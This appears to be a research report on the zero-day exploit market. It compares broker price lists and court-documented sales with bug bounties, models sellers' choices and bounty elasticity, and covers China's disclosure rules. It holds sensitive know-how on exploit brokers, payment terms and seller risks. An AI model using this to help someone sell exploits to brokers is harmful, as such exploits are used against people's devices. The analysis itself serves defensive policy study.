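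His arrest can explain only a small part of the difference between $4 million and $1.3 million. Most of the rest presumably depended on updates and on the exploits staying useful. If he received only $1.3 million, the $2 million contract brought him at most $1 million, because $300,000 came from the last sale. But Zero Day points out that the court papers give $1.3 million as a minimum for upfront payments, so he may have been paid more.

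The $2 million contract also allows a rare comparison between an advertised price and a real one. Prosecutors described it as "consistent with a public bug bounty" that Operation Zero had announced that September. It falls within the announced range, but that range was wide, from $200,000 to $20 million. The $20 million was the maximum for a phone exploit, while Williams sold components, and prosecutors have never disclosed which products they attacked. Comparing that maximum with the average of $162,500 therefore doesn't show that the broker pays less than one per cent of what it advertises.

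Several facts suggest that he sold cheaply. He had not paid for the development, so any price was a profit. He used a false name, John Taylor, and could hardly have sued over an unpaid instalment. He could not offer the code to Trenchant's customers, the US government and its allies, because they might have recognised it. He also could not honestly promise exclusivity, because his employer still had the exploits. His lawyer told the court that he had picked the items he thought least likely to do harm, which may not have been the most valuable.

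On the other hand, Operation Zero may not have known that it was buying stolen goods. Williams removed the details that would have identified him or his company, and it is unclear whether the broker ever learned who John Taylor was. If it thought he was an independent researcher, it had less reason to demand a discount, and its prices may be close to what it would have paid any capable seller it didn't know. Prosecutors said Williams chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market.

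The case suggests that the same code was worth much more to Trenchant, an established supplier. Williams told the FBI that two of the eight items, including the exploit he had sold for $240,000, were worth about $35 million, apparently in lost revenue. A firm like Trenchant can sell one product to several governments and charge for maintaining it, so its revenue from a product can exceed the price of a single sale. The $35 million figure is also uncertain. Prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution, but the court ordered $10 million on top of the $1.3 million Williams had already agreed to repay, Zero Day reported. Even the $10 million is about two and a half times what Operation Zero had promised for all eight items.

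During the period of the sales, Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. A broker that can resell an exploit several times can afford to pay more for it than any one customer would, but in this case Williams received none of the extra revenue.

He also earned more from his job than from the thefts. Prosecutors say Trenchant paid him over $2.25 million in the same years. Brokers have to compete partly with the salaries that people with such skills can earn legally.

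### How reliable the figures are

The sources above differ in how much they prove. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court record | Williams's contracts with Operation Zero | Conceals which products the exploits attacked |
| Leaked document | Hacking Team's emails; the NSA's 2013 budget | Covers one buyer, at one time |
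| Official statement | The State Department's figure of $1.3 million for Williams's sales | The government chooses what to disclose |
| Named source in the press | The Grugq's $250,000 iPhone sale | The source may be advertising |
| Price list | Crowdfense's $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone | States a maximum, with no proof that anyone received it |
| Forum listing | $17,000 for a tool to get into iCloud accounts | The product may not work or even exist |

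Court records are the strongest source mainly for payments, because investigators can trace them. In Williams's case, investigators had the contracts and the cryptocurrency receipts, and he admitted the sales. The $35 million loss appeared in the same proceedings, but it began as Williams's own estimate. Miller's account of his Linux sale is about as strong as a named source in the press, because he was the seller and signed the account, but nobody on the buyer's side has confirmed the price. The $900,000 figure for the FBI also rests on newspaper reporting.

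Criminal forums have the lowest prices and are the least reliable. In 2015 sellers on a hidden marketplace called TheRealDeal asked $17,000 for the iCloud tool and $8,000 for an Android exploit. In 2024 sellers on two Russian-language forums asked roughly $50,000 to $250,000 for Windows exploits. These prices are closer to a criminal gang's budget than to a state's, though a state could buy there too. An anonymous seller may be offering a fake, a flaw that already has a fix, or code that many other people have bought, and the buyer has little recourse.

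The sales that remain secret probably differ systematically from those that become public. Leaks and prosecutions reveal the dealings of people who failed to keep them secret, such as a spyware company that stored its suppliers' offers in unencrypted email. An intelligence agency with a trusted supplier leaves much less evidence. In 2025, Roberts and colleagues interviewed people from offensive hacking firms and others who deal with exploit brokers, but even they had to keep their sources anonymous.

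For the same reason, the publicly known American purchases may be cheaper than the typical one. DeSombre Bernsen found that US agencies prefer to buy through large contractors and insist on very high levels of accuracy, trust and stealth, which pushes them toward the most expensive exploits. Freelancers like Miller and Toropov sold outside that system. She reports that China buys from many smaller contractors on shorter contracts, and keeps using an exploit after the flaw becomes public. The average exploit may therefore cost China less, but too few Chinese prices are public to check this.

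Secrecy also hides failed sales, which would lower researchers' average earnings if they were counted. Realised prices leave out an exploit that a researcher spends a year on and cannot sell, or one that the software's maker fixes a week before the sale. Any comparison of a broker's offer with a bounty has to allow for this unpaid work as well as for very large sales that nobody has disclosed.

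## Do a bounty and a broker's price buy the same thing?

The ratio of a broker's price to a bounty is informative only if the two buyers want roughly the same product. Crowdfense lists $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain, which is more than 6,000 times HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090 and 3.5 times Apple's top award. The first ratio mostly compares a complete attack on a phone with small flaws in company websites, which no broker advertises for.

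Pesoli and colleagues argue that bounties and exploit prices are not equivalent, even for serious flaws. In their model, a product's price depends on its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, whether it can be used in a real operation, its legal and disclosure risks, and the available substitutes. A software company and a spy agency could differ on all of these for the same flaw.

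*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes four products and identifies who buys each. Bounty programs buy defects, which are the flaws themselves. Brokers buy exploit primitives, which are tested ways to get something useful out of a flaw, such as reading memory that should be off limits. Governments buy either chains, which combine primitives into a complete attack, or access, which is what the final customer wants, such as the contents of somebody's inbox. According to a US indictment Ellis cites, i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

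Ellis told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he is best known for founding Bugcrowd, a bounty platform. He therefore has a commercial reason to argue that bounties look small only because people compare them with the wrong thing, but Pesoli and colleagues draw much the same distinctions.

### A report and a working exploit

A company can start fixing a flaw once its engineers understand it, so most bounties pay for a convincing report. A broker's customers need code that already works reliably and is hard to detect. Crowdfense considers only fully functional exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

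Pesoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Several hundred attempts to write exploits, at a cost of about $4,000, produced two that worked, and only in a test environment with some of the browser's defences removed. All 22 findings were useful to Mozilla, but a broker would have had nothing to sell. Newer models are better at writing exploits, so the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them has probably narrowed.

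The largest bounties pay for something closer to what brokers buy. Apple pays its top awards only when the researcher's attack captures one of the markers in its software, so its $2 million award, which Ellis lists under defects, is actually for a demonstrated exploit chain. Google also pays extra for persistence, which spies value. It offers $1.5 million for an attack on its Pixel phones that needs no action by the owner, defeats the phone's security chip and persists on the device, and $750,000 for the same attack without persistence, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. Even so, an attack demonstrated to Apple or Google doesn't have to go unnoticed on a stranger's phone.

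### One flaw and a complete chain

In a shorter edition of the essay, Ellis uses a talk by the exploit developer Mark Dowd to show how exploit chains have grown. Taking full control of an iPhone required about five components in 2015 and about ten in 2019. A researcher who has found only one of these components cannot sell a full chain.

Crowdfense also buys partial chains, at prices it sets case by case, and its payouts start at $10,000. For some steps, its offers are close to Apple's. It offers hundreds of thousands of dollars for an exploit that escapes the Chrome or Safari sandbox, and Apple offers up to $300,000 for one that escapes Safari's. Their offers differ by several million dollars only for complete chains.

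A company also needs to buy fewer flaws than a broker does, since fixing one essential flaw breaks the whole chain. Suppose ten people each hold one of the ten flaws in a $5 million chain. An equal split would give each of them $500,000, so a company could stop the attack by paying one of them slightly more than that. If one person holds all ten flaws, the company has to compete with the full $5 million.

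### Disclosure and secrecy

A July 2026 lawsuit shows what secrecy is worth to firms that sell exploits. Magnet Forensics, a Canadian firm that sells phone-hacking tools to police and other government customers, sued a former contractor and a rival firm, Paradigm Shift, over a flaw in two generations of iPhone chips. According to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026), Magnet alleges that the contractor passed the secret to Paradigm Shift, which then disclosed it on its blog. *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Magnet says the publication drew Apple's attention to the flaw and created a risk of a fix, which would sharply reduce the tool's value to existing customers.

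A researcher can't normally collect both the bounty and the broker's price in full. Reporting a flaw to Apple destroys most of its value to a broker, and a researcher who sells to a broker usually has to promise not to report it. Part of the broker's price pays for that promise.

Hacking contests help separate the effect of secrecy from the other differences, because they pay for working exploits, as brokers do, but the products' makers then learn of the flaws. Exploits against Google's Pixel 10 earned a total of $560,000 at the Pwn2Own contest in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026). The broker Crowdfense lists a price of up to $5 million for a single Android exploit chain. Secrecy probably accounts for some of that difference, but the contest entries may also have been less powerful than the chain Crowdfense wants.

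### Instalments, upkeep and legal risk

A bounty is normally a single payment that the researcher keeps even if the company fixes the flaw the next day, whereas a broker pays in instalments that stop once a fix comes out. The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018) gives a typical split of one half followed by two quarters, 30 days apart, which matches Netragard's terms. Ellis writes that Q-recon, a brokerage whose founder described its terms in 2019, paid nothing in advance. The seller received a share after about two weeks of testing and the rest over three to six months.

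Sellers have tried to shift this risk back to the buyer. Before his third sale to Hacking Team, Vitaliy Toropov asked for full payment up front and offered a free replacement if the bug was fixed within two months. According to Tsyrklevich, Hacking Team worried that these terms left it without a warranty, and the two sides split the payments as before.

The broker's price may also include months of maintenance, because each software update can break an exploit. Ellis estimates that on well-defended products, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months of an exploit chain going into use. In his example, a $7 million chain needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million in the first year. The estimate seems to rest mainly on Dowd's experience, since developers don't publish their accounts. The contract determines whether the seller or the buyer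 pays for maintenance, and a price list doesn't show which.

Bounty hunters run risks too, such as a low severity rating or an earlier report of the same flaw.

The bounty is legally much safer, because a researcher who follows the program's rules has the company's permission. A researcher who sells to a broker may need to comply with export controls, and Crowdfense's director told Vice in 2018 that compliance was the researchers' responsibility. The buyer may also be unreliable. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) reported that two convicted felons were running a company that advertised millions of dollars for zero-days.

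Peter Williams's prison sentence is weaker evidence of legal risk than it seems. CyberScoop reported that he pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft, a crime that researchers do not commit when they sell their own work to a lawful buyer.

### Prices for matched products

The table compares Crowdfense's 2024 prices with the nearest bounty for each product. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* gives the messenger price, and Android Authority (2026) gives Google's Chrome reward. All figures are advertised prices and exclude bonuses.

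| Product | Crowdfense's listed price | Nearest bounty maximum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, no action by the owner | $5 million to $7 million | Apple: $2 million | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Android phone, no action by the owner | Up to $5 million | Google: $1.5 million with persistence, $750,000 without | 3.3 or 6.7 |
| Chrome browser | $2 million to $3 million | Google: $250,000 | 8 to 12 |
| Safari browser | $2.5 million to $3.5 million | Apple: $1 million | 2.5 to 3.5 |
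| iMessage | $3 million to $5 million | Apple: $2 million for control of the kernel, $350,000 for less | 1.5 to 2.5, or 9 to 14 |

The ratio in the iMessage row depends heavily on which Apple bounty is compared with Crowdfense's price. For an attack that arrives over the network and needs no action by the owner, Apple pays $2 million if it reaches the kernel and $350,000 if it reaches only the part of the system where ordinary programs run. Crowdfense pays less for an iMessage exploit than for a whole-iPhone exploit, so it may accept one that stops short of the kernel. If it does, the higher ratio, which uses the $350,000 bounty, is the better comparison.

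The Android and Chrome comparisons are both inexact, but in opposite directions. Google's Android award requires an attack on the Pixel's security chip, which Crowdfense may not ask for, so Google could be paying for a harder attack. For Chrome, Crowdfense wants an exploit that also gains greater control of the computer, while Google's reward covers an attack on the browser. Part of the large Chrome ratio therefore reflects an additional flaw, which might earn a separate bounty from the maker of the operating system.

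The iPhone ratio also depends on the broker and the date. Operation Zero's $20 million offer would make it 10. When Crowdfense published its list, Apple's top award was $1 million and the ratio was between 5 and 7. Apple halved the ratio in 2025 by doubling the award. But if Crowdfense's unpublished prices rose by 44 per cent a year, the rate Dellago and colleagues found for earlier lists, they would have doubled within two years and restored the old ratio. Public lists may well lag behind actual prices. Operation Zero's chief executive said in 2023 that Crowdfense and Zerodium were probably paying more than they advertised, according to SecurityWeek.

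### Adjusting one ratio for risk

A seller cares about the expected payment. The following example starts from the low end of Crowdfense's listed iPhone price range, which is 2.5 times Apple's top listed award.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's listed price | $5 million | Published |
| Share of the list price the broker agrees to pay | 50 per cent | Assumed |
| Schedule | Half at once, then two quarters | Typical terms, according to The Register |
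| Chance that the flaw is still unfixed at the second payment | 80 per cent | Assumed |
| Chance that it is still unfixed at the third | 60 per cent | Assumed |
| Bounty | $2 million | Published |
| Chance of the full award, with nothing otherwise | 80 per cent | Assumed |

The seller can then expect:

- from the broker: $5 million × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6) = $5 million × 0.5 × 0.85 = $2.125 million
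- from the bounty: $2 million × 0.8 = $1.6 million

The ratio of the broker's payment to the bounty falls from 2.5 to about 1.3. The seller has to use the remaining $525,000 difference to cover legal advice, any upkeep and the extra work of making the exploit reliable. If a middleman also takes 15 per cent of the broker's payment, the ratio falls to 1.1.

Nearly all of this reduction comes from the assumption that the broker agrees to pay only half its list price. If it agrees to pay the full list price, the expected payment is $4.25 million and the ratio is about 2.7. This is slightly above the ratio of the listed prices, because missed instalments reduce the broker's payment by 15 per cent on average, while the chance of a rejected claim reduces the expected bounty by 20 per cent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the bounty is worth more only if the broker agrees to pay less than about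 38 per cent of its list price.

There is little evidence for any particular discount. Ellis calls a broker's price list a "bounding curve", meaning an upper limit. But he relies on comparing Operation Zero's maximum for a phone chain with Williams's average for components, even though he tells readers to keep those two products separate. The 80 per cent chance of a full award is no better supported, since nobody is known to have collected Apple's $2 million. If that chance were 40 per cent, the ratio would be about 2.7 even if the broker paid half.

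Crowdfense advertises more than the nearest bounty for every product in the table, but the raw ratios don't show how much more a seller would earn, or whether the seller would earn more at all. Without evidence that sellers would earn more, we can't infer that the best flaws go to brokers because brokers pay more. That pessimistic inference is at least plausible for complete phone chains, because brokers and bounty programs want similar things. For the ordinary flaws that make up most bounty reports, brokers may not make an offer.

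### An AI developer's own service

No broker publishes a price for breaking into an AI developer's own online service. Crowdfense's program covers phones, browsers, messengers, business software and wireless components, according to SecurityWeek and Security Affairs. Bounties for such services exist. Apple, for example, offers $1 million for a remote attack that runs an intruder's code on Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. But without a broker's price to compare them with, no ratio can be calculated.

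Criminal forums don't supply the missing evidence. The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied exploits that sellers advertised there between January and October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 5 per cent concerned Google's services, including a tool that supposedly took over a Google account after one click. The other products it names, such as office software, website plug-ins and payment terminals, don't include any AI service.

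Brokers have practical reasons to prefer phone exploits. A researcher can legally buy an iPhone and test an exploit on it, and the broker can resell it to several governments with different targets. To test an exploit on a company's servers, the researcher generally has to attack them, which is a crime in many countries without the company's permission. The company can also fix its own servers without waiting for millions of customers to install an update.

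Someone may be willing to pay even where there is no list price. A state that wants one company's secrets can assign the job to its own agency or hire a contractor to deliver access by any method. Ellis writes that leaked i-Soon documents put the price of breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000. That sum bought entry to one organisation, so it is little guide to what a flaw in the ministry's software would have cost.

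## Would researchers hand over more serious flaws if bounties paid more?

A higher bounty could bring in more serious flaws by persuading people who already hold one to report it instead of selling it, and by persuading people to search where they otherwise wouldn't. When Google raised its rewards in 2024, people reported many more flaws in its most important systems, probably because they searched harder. Nobody has measured how many sellers would choose a higher bounty over a broker, so any estimate has to start from what sellers gain and lose.

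### The seller's choice

Take a freelance researcher who has a working exploit and could go to either buyer. Reporting the flaw is the better choice if

expected bounty + reputation and legal safety > expected sale price − risk − cost of delay − moral cost

The expected bounty and the expected sale price already account for the chance that some of the money never arrives. Public credit for reporting a flaw can lead to a job, but someone who sells to a broker has to keep quiet. Risk includes being cheated by a buyer or prosecuted. Moral cost is what the researcher would give up to avoid seeing the exploit used against, say, a journalist.

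In the earlier example of an iPhone exploit chain, the sale was worth $525,000 more than the bounty after adjusting for the risk of non-payment. A researcher would report the flaw if the other terms were worth more than $525,000 to them. If Apple raised its award from $2 million to $2.5 million, with an 80 per cent chance of payment, the expected bounty would rise by $400,000 and the gap would shrink to $125,000. Researchers who value the other terms at between $125,000 and $525,000 would switch to reporting. Those who value them at more than $525,000 would already have reported, and those who value them at less than $125,000 would still sell.

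Factors other than price can matter a lot. Researchers told DeSombre Bernsen that foreign intelligence officers approach them at conferences, falsely claiming to work for the United States or its close allies. North Korean hackers have also targeted researchers to steal their exploits. Income from selling exploits is irregular, and a small firm that depends on one or two sales a year can go bankrupt if one exploit is faulty.

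Reporting a flaw can carry legal risk, which companies can reduce without raising rewards. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers, in which nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw for fear of legal trouble because the company had no published policy on receiving reports. A promise not to sue might have persuaded more of them to report than a larger bounty would have.

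Some hackers may even see selling exploits to their own country's intelligence service as morally good. According to DeSombre Bernsen, some people stay in offensive work because they believe in the mission, and many of them used to work for the government. Other American hackers still distrust the government and would want a higher price from it.

### Who would not switch

Employees of intelligence agencies and offensive hacking firms generally don't own the flaws they find at work. Secretly reporting an employer's flaw to Apple could be theft, as it was when Peter Williams sold Trenchant's exploits to Operation Zero. A larger bounty wouldn't change that. It might persuade some employees to resign and work independently, but that would affect only the flaws they found after leaving.

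Their employers also consider more than price when choosing customers. Ellis paraphrases the exploit developer Mark Dowd as saying that his former company did hardly any selling and accepted new customers only if existing ones it trusted recommended them. A firm like that would risk its whole business if it reported a customer's exploit to the software's maker for a single bounty.

These firms supply a large share of the exploits that governments use. DeSombre Bernsen cites Google figures for 2023 and 2024 showing that commercial vendors with government customers accounted for about half of the zero-days that Google found attackers using. Some of those vendors buy from freelancers, whom a bounty could reach, so the share beyond the reach of bounties is probably smaller.

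Researchers at the other extreme would never sell to a broker. They already report what they find, so a higher bounty can't change whether they report a flaw, but it can change how long they search and what they search for.

### How reports responded to higher rewards

Economists measure how reports respond to rewards with an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. An elasticity of 0.2 means that raising the reward by 10 per cent increases the number of reports by about 2 per cent.

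Sridhar and Ng estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounties was between 0.1 and 0.2, using more than 50,000 valid reports on HackerOne between 2014 and 2020. They compared each program's monthly count of valid reports with its average bounty, controlling for the program's age, its speed in resolving reports and other characteristics. In their main estimates, the coefficient on the logarithm of the bounty is about 0.7 to 0.8, so a 10 per cent higher bounty goes with less than a tenth of an extra report a month. The median program received four reports a month.

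This result is weak evidence about serious flaws. The median bounty in the data was only $367, and the study did not control for severity, which its authors think made the estimate too low. HackerOne's program managers told them that the best hackers care most about price and newcomers care least, because newcomers want experience and exposure. The study also relies on differences in bounties that companies set themselves, so something else about those companies could explain part of the result.

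Google's reward increase is a better test. In July 2024, the company raised its top reward for flaws in its online services from $31,337 to $101,010, after barely changing its rewards since 2013. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied the effects using Google's internal records of 957 flaws from 487 researchers in 2023 and 2024. They left out flaws from special events and grants, and used two Google programs with unchanged price lists for comparison.

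Google sorts its systems into tiers by importance. Tier 0 contains those where a flaw could have global impact, and Google raised rewards the most for that tier.

| | Flaws per month before | Flaws per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| Tier 0 flaws | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.24 |

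The overall elasticity is close to the one from HackerOne, but the figure for Tier 0 is about 35 times higher. The Tier 0 figure rests on few cases, since the monthly rates imply six flaws in the eighteen months before the increase and twenty in the six months after it. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore wide, from 2.2 to 32.4, though even an elasticity of 2.2 is a strong response.

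The reports also improved in quality, with the number that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rising from 1.5 to about 5.7 a month. Researchers reported more flaws of high or critical severity, but the share of all flaws with those ratings did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Severity is a rating of what an attack can do and is separate from Google's tiers, which describe the system under attack. The clearest effect of the higher payouts was that researchers examined more important systems.

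Google did not attract more new hunters than usual after raising its bounties. Wang and colleagues found that the increase brought in a few very productive newcomers, but that existing participants contributed most to the rise in high-value flaws. The share of flaws from Tier 2 fell by about half, which suggests that some people moved to better-paid targets. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who respond to pay, from people who happen to notice a flaw while using a Google product and would report it for a modest sum.

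The extra flaws were cheap compared with what brokers pay. Multiplying the monthly counts by the average payments gives a total of about $53,000 a month before the increase and $202,000 after it. Even if Google gained only three more Tier 0 flaws a month, each cost about $50,000, plus the staff time to check and fix it. Much of the additional money paid for flaws that hunters would probably have reported at the old prices.

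The increases may have other causes. In October 2024, Google moved its cloud products into a separate program, and the publicity may have attracted hunters. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 flaws and exceptional reports remained. They could not rule out that the number of flaws available to find, or what brokers were offering, had changed.

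Brokers probably had little to do with the result. Google runs separate programs for Chrome and Android, the products brokers advertise prices for, and brokers don't publish prices for flaws in its online services. The hunters who found more Tier 0 flaws had probably been spending their time on something else. A company that wants outsiders to examine its own servers can therefore get more of this work done by raising its bounties, without outbidding anyone. The study doesn't show how many sellers of phone exploits would switch from brokers to bounties.

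Some of the extra searching that higher bounties attract may be drawn away from other companies' programs. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that discoveries peaked within weeks of a program's launch and then declined. Rewards rose as flaws became harder to find, but the chance of finding another fell faster. In the paper's model, a hunter's expected payoff from one program falls roughly in proportion to *k*^−0.45, where *k* is the number of flaws the hunter has found there. At the tenth flaw, it is about 35 per cent of what it was at the first. The expected payoff across all programs together rises slowly, so hunters do better by switching programs.

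Maillart and colleagues also estimated that each new program launched in a given month reduced reports to each existing program by about 1.2. Sridhar and Ng, who also had data on private programs, found no statistically significant effect. They point out that companies may launch programs because existing ones are doing well, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If hunters move between programs, an AI developer that raises its bounty could draw some of them away from software the developer also depends on.

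### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese rules in force since 2021 forbid giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore report an iPhone flaw to Apple, but may not sell it to a broker in Dubai. The rules also require suppliers to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it.

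Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that these rules, together with China's Data Security Law, give the state first access to zero-days. According to Ellis, the national vulnerability database also gives the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, first refusal on disclosed flaws.

The evidence for this includes the database's publication dates. Ellis cites analyses in which the Chinese database published flaws before its American counterpart 43 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent of the time when Chinese state-linked groups were exploiting them. The Chinese database's operators later changed 267 publication dates, apparently to hide how long the ministry had spent evaluating the flaws.

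Chinese researchers may still report flaws to foreign companies for a bounty, but those companies can no longer count on keeping the flaws from the Chinese state. A foreign company that supplies its product in China may have to notify the ministry itself. If it did so after 48 hours and then took two months to fix the flaw, the state would have nearly all of that time to use it. The report would help defend against China only if the company fixed the flaw before the attack, though it could be as useful as any other report against other countries.

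A higher bounty could therefore help the Chinese state if it led researchers in China to find more flaws that the state then learned about. How often this happens depends on how many companies comply and how quickly Chinese agencies can turn a report into a working exploit, neither of which is public.

China also competes for researchers abroad. According to DeSombre Bernsen, it increasingly recruits from the Middle East and East Asia, and analysts believe it has deliberately made it easy for foreigners to offer flaws to its government. A foreigner who would need several middlemen to reach an American agency might therefore find a Chinese buyer sooner.

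### An auction between attackers and defenders

This report has so far treated the broker's price as fixed, but buyers may respond to one another. *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020) models the sale of one exploit to two kinds of buyer. Attackers want to use the exploit, and any number of them can do so at once. Defenders want to fix the flaw, and once one of them learns the details, the exploit becomes worthless to every attacker.

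In the model, the seller shows all the attackers the full exploit before they bid, so they can check that it is new to them. The seller tells the defenders only what the exploit can do, since they could otherwise fix the flaw without paying. The auction then sets the date when the seller reveals the flaw to the defenders. Attackers bid for a later date, and defenders bid for an earlier one. An attacker can't simply use the exploit and refuse to pay, because a low bid makes the seller reveal the flaw sooner.

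One payment rule in the paper charges each buyer for the loss that its presence causes the others. Under this rule, buyers do best by bidding what the outcome is worth to them. Suppose that keeping the flaw secret for the whole period is worth $2 million to agency A and $1 million to agency B, with the value building up evenly over the period. The result depends on what an immediate fix is worth to the software's maker.

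| Value of a fix to the maker | Outcome | A pays | B pays | Maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Flaw stays secret | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2.5 million | Flaw stays secret | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $0 |
| $2.8 million | Flaw stays secret | $1.8 million | $0.8 million | $0 |
| $3.1 million | Maker fixes it at once | $0 | $0 | $3 million |

The maker has to outbid both agencies together, because the agencies can share the exploit but the maker can't share the fix with them. A $2.8 million bid would beat either agency alone but loses to the two together. It still makes the agencies pay the seller $2.6 million. If the maker raises its bid from $2.5 million to $2.8 million, the attack becomes $600,000 more expensive, but the flaw remains unfixed.

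Unlike the buyers in this auction, companies usually publish a bounty in advance instead of bidding for a particular exploit, though a seller can still use the bounty to bargain with a broker. Real sellers also weigh the other terms in the inequality, whereas sellers in the model care only about money. Guo and colleagues also assume that a defender fixes the flaw immediately, which is more realistic for an AI developer's own servers than for phones.

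The US government is also hard to classify as either an attacker or a defender. According to DeSombre Bernsen, officials review exploits that it buys individually and decide whether to tell the software's maker, although an agency can get a waiver for urgent needs. Some flaws that researchers sell to the government may therefore still reach the maker.

### Can companies win a bidding war?

A common objection to higher bounties is that states can always pay more. If Apple raises its award, brokers raise their offers, and both sides pay more for the same flaws. The auction model supports part of this objection, because when the maker is outbid, its bids still raise the seller's earnings without getting the flaw fixed.

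A bounty doesn't have to match the broker's price to attract many sellers. In the iPhone example, if a hundred freelancers each held such an exploit, and the value they placed on reputation, safety and the other terms were spread evenly between nothing and $1 million, about 48 would report the flaw for an award of $2 million. About 88 would report it for $2.5 million, which is still only half of the broker's $5 million list price. The even spread is an assumption, and nobody knows the real one.

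This works only if the broker leaves its offer unchanged. The example assumed that a seller receives 85 per cent of the agreed price on average, so if the broker raised that price by about $470,000, the expected payment would rise by $400,000 and the original split would return. The company would then receive 48 reports, as before, but pay more for each.

But a broker's customers can't keep doing this for every exploit, because their budgets are limited. The NSA's 2013 budget for buying vulnerabilities would have covered 25 exploits at $1 million each but only 16 at $1.5 million. DeSombre Bernsen reports that American agencies already face rising exploit prices with stagnant budgets. Higher prices would leave such an agency with fewer exploits even if it were never outbid. The increase would do much less to stop a top-priority operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, which may need only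 one exploit chain.

Companies can also compete in ways that are harder for a broker to match. In 2015, HackerOne and researchers from MIT and Harvard simulated the zero-day market. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* reports that price alone does not control the market, and that rewarding tools and techniques for finding flaws is a more efficient way to drain attackers' stockpiles. A bounty buys one flaw at a time, while a good tool can find many, including some that attackers hold. BizTech's *Bug Bounties Aren't Always the Best Solution for Software Vulnerabilities* (2015) concluded that bounties have limited effectiveness. HackerOne, which sells bounty programs, emphasised that bounties still help to find flaws faster, especially in less mature software. The argument for tools is stronger now that an AI model can find hundreds of flaws for a single Firefox release.

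Another option is to pay for researchers' time. Sridhar and Ng describe a Google scheme that gave established hackers a retainer for taking part regularly, with bonuses for results. Unlike an ordinary bounty or a broker's price, a retainer pays researchers for the months in which they find nothing. It could also appeal to people who work for offensive firms for the steady income. They can't bring the flaws their employers hold, but they could look for new ones.

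## How often do bounty hunters find the flaws that attackers already hold?

An intelligence agency can lose a flaw it never sells if someone else finds and reports it. Suppose an agency has used a Chrome flaw for two years when a student finds the same flaw and reports it to Google for a bounty. Once Google releases the fix, the agency's exploit stops working on every updated computer. Google did not have to outbid anyone, and it may never learn that the agency had the flaw. The pessimistic inference holds only if this seldom happens.

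*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the programs for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, points out that a report's value depends on both the flaw's severity and the chance that an attacker would have found it before the company's own experts did. A report of a severe flaw is worth little to the defender if no attacker would ever have found it.

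### Estimates from before AI bug finding

The best evidence about flaws that attackers hold comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017). They obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group they call BUSBY. More than half of the flaws these exploits used were still unknown to the public when the data ended. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery. About a quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

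Ablon and Bogart also estimated how much of a stockpile outsiders discover and disclose in a given period. The median was about 5.7 per cent over a year, 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. The annual figure may be low. If flaws expired at a steady rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13 per cent would expire each year. The one-year results varied widely around the median.

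Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average. If they expired at a constant rate, about half would be gone within a year. They may have been short-lived because sellers offered the same code to several buyers, or because the flaws were easier to find. Either way, an attacker who depends on brokers could lose exploits much faster than one with its own researchers.

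Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objected that the study's dataset was small and perhaps unusual, and that it showed how often flaws become public rather than how often a rival state secretly finds them. The second objection matters for the debate the study was meant to inform, over whether governments should stockpile flaws. It matters less for bounties, because a bounty deprives an attacker of a flaw only when somebody reports it to the software's maker.

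Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate. Of the more than 2,600 flaws they examined, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7 per cent had been reported by at least two different parties. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android, but only two of the 57 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a second finder.

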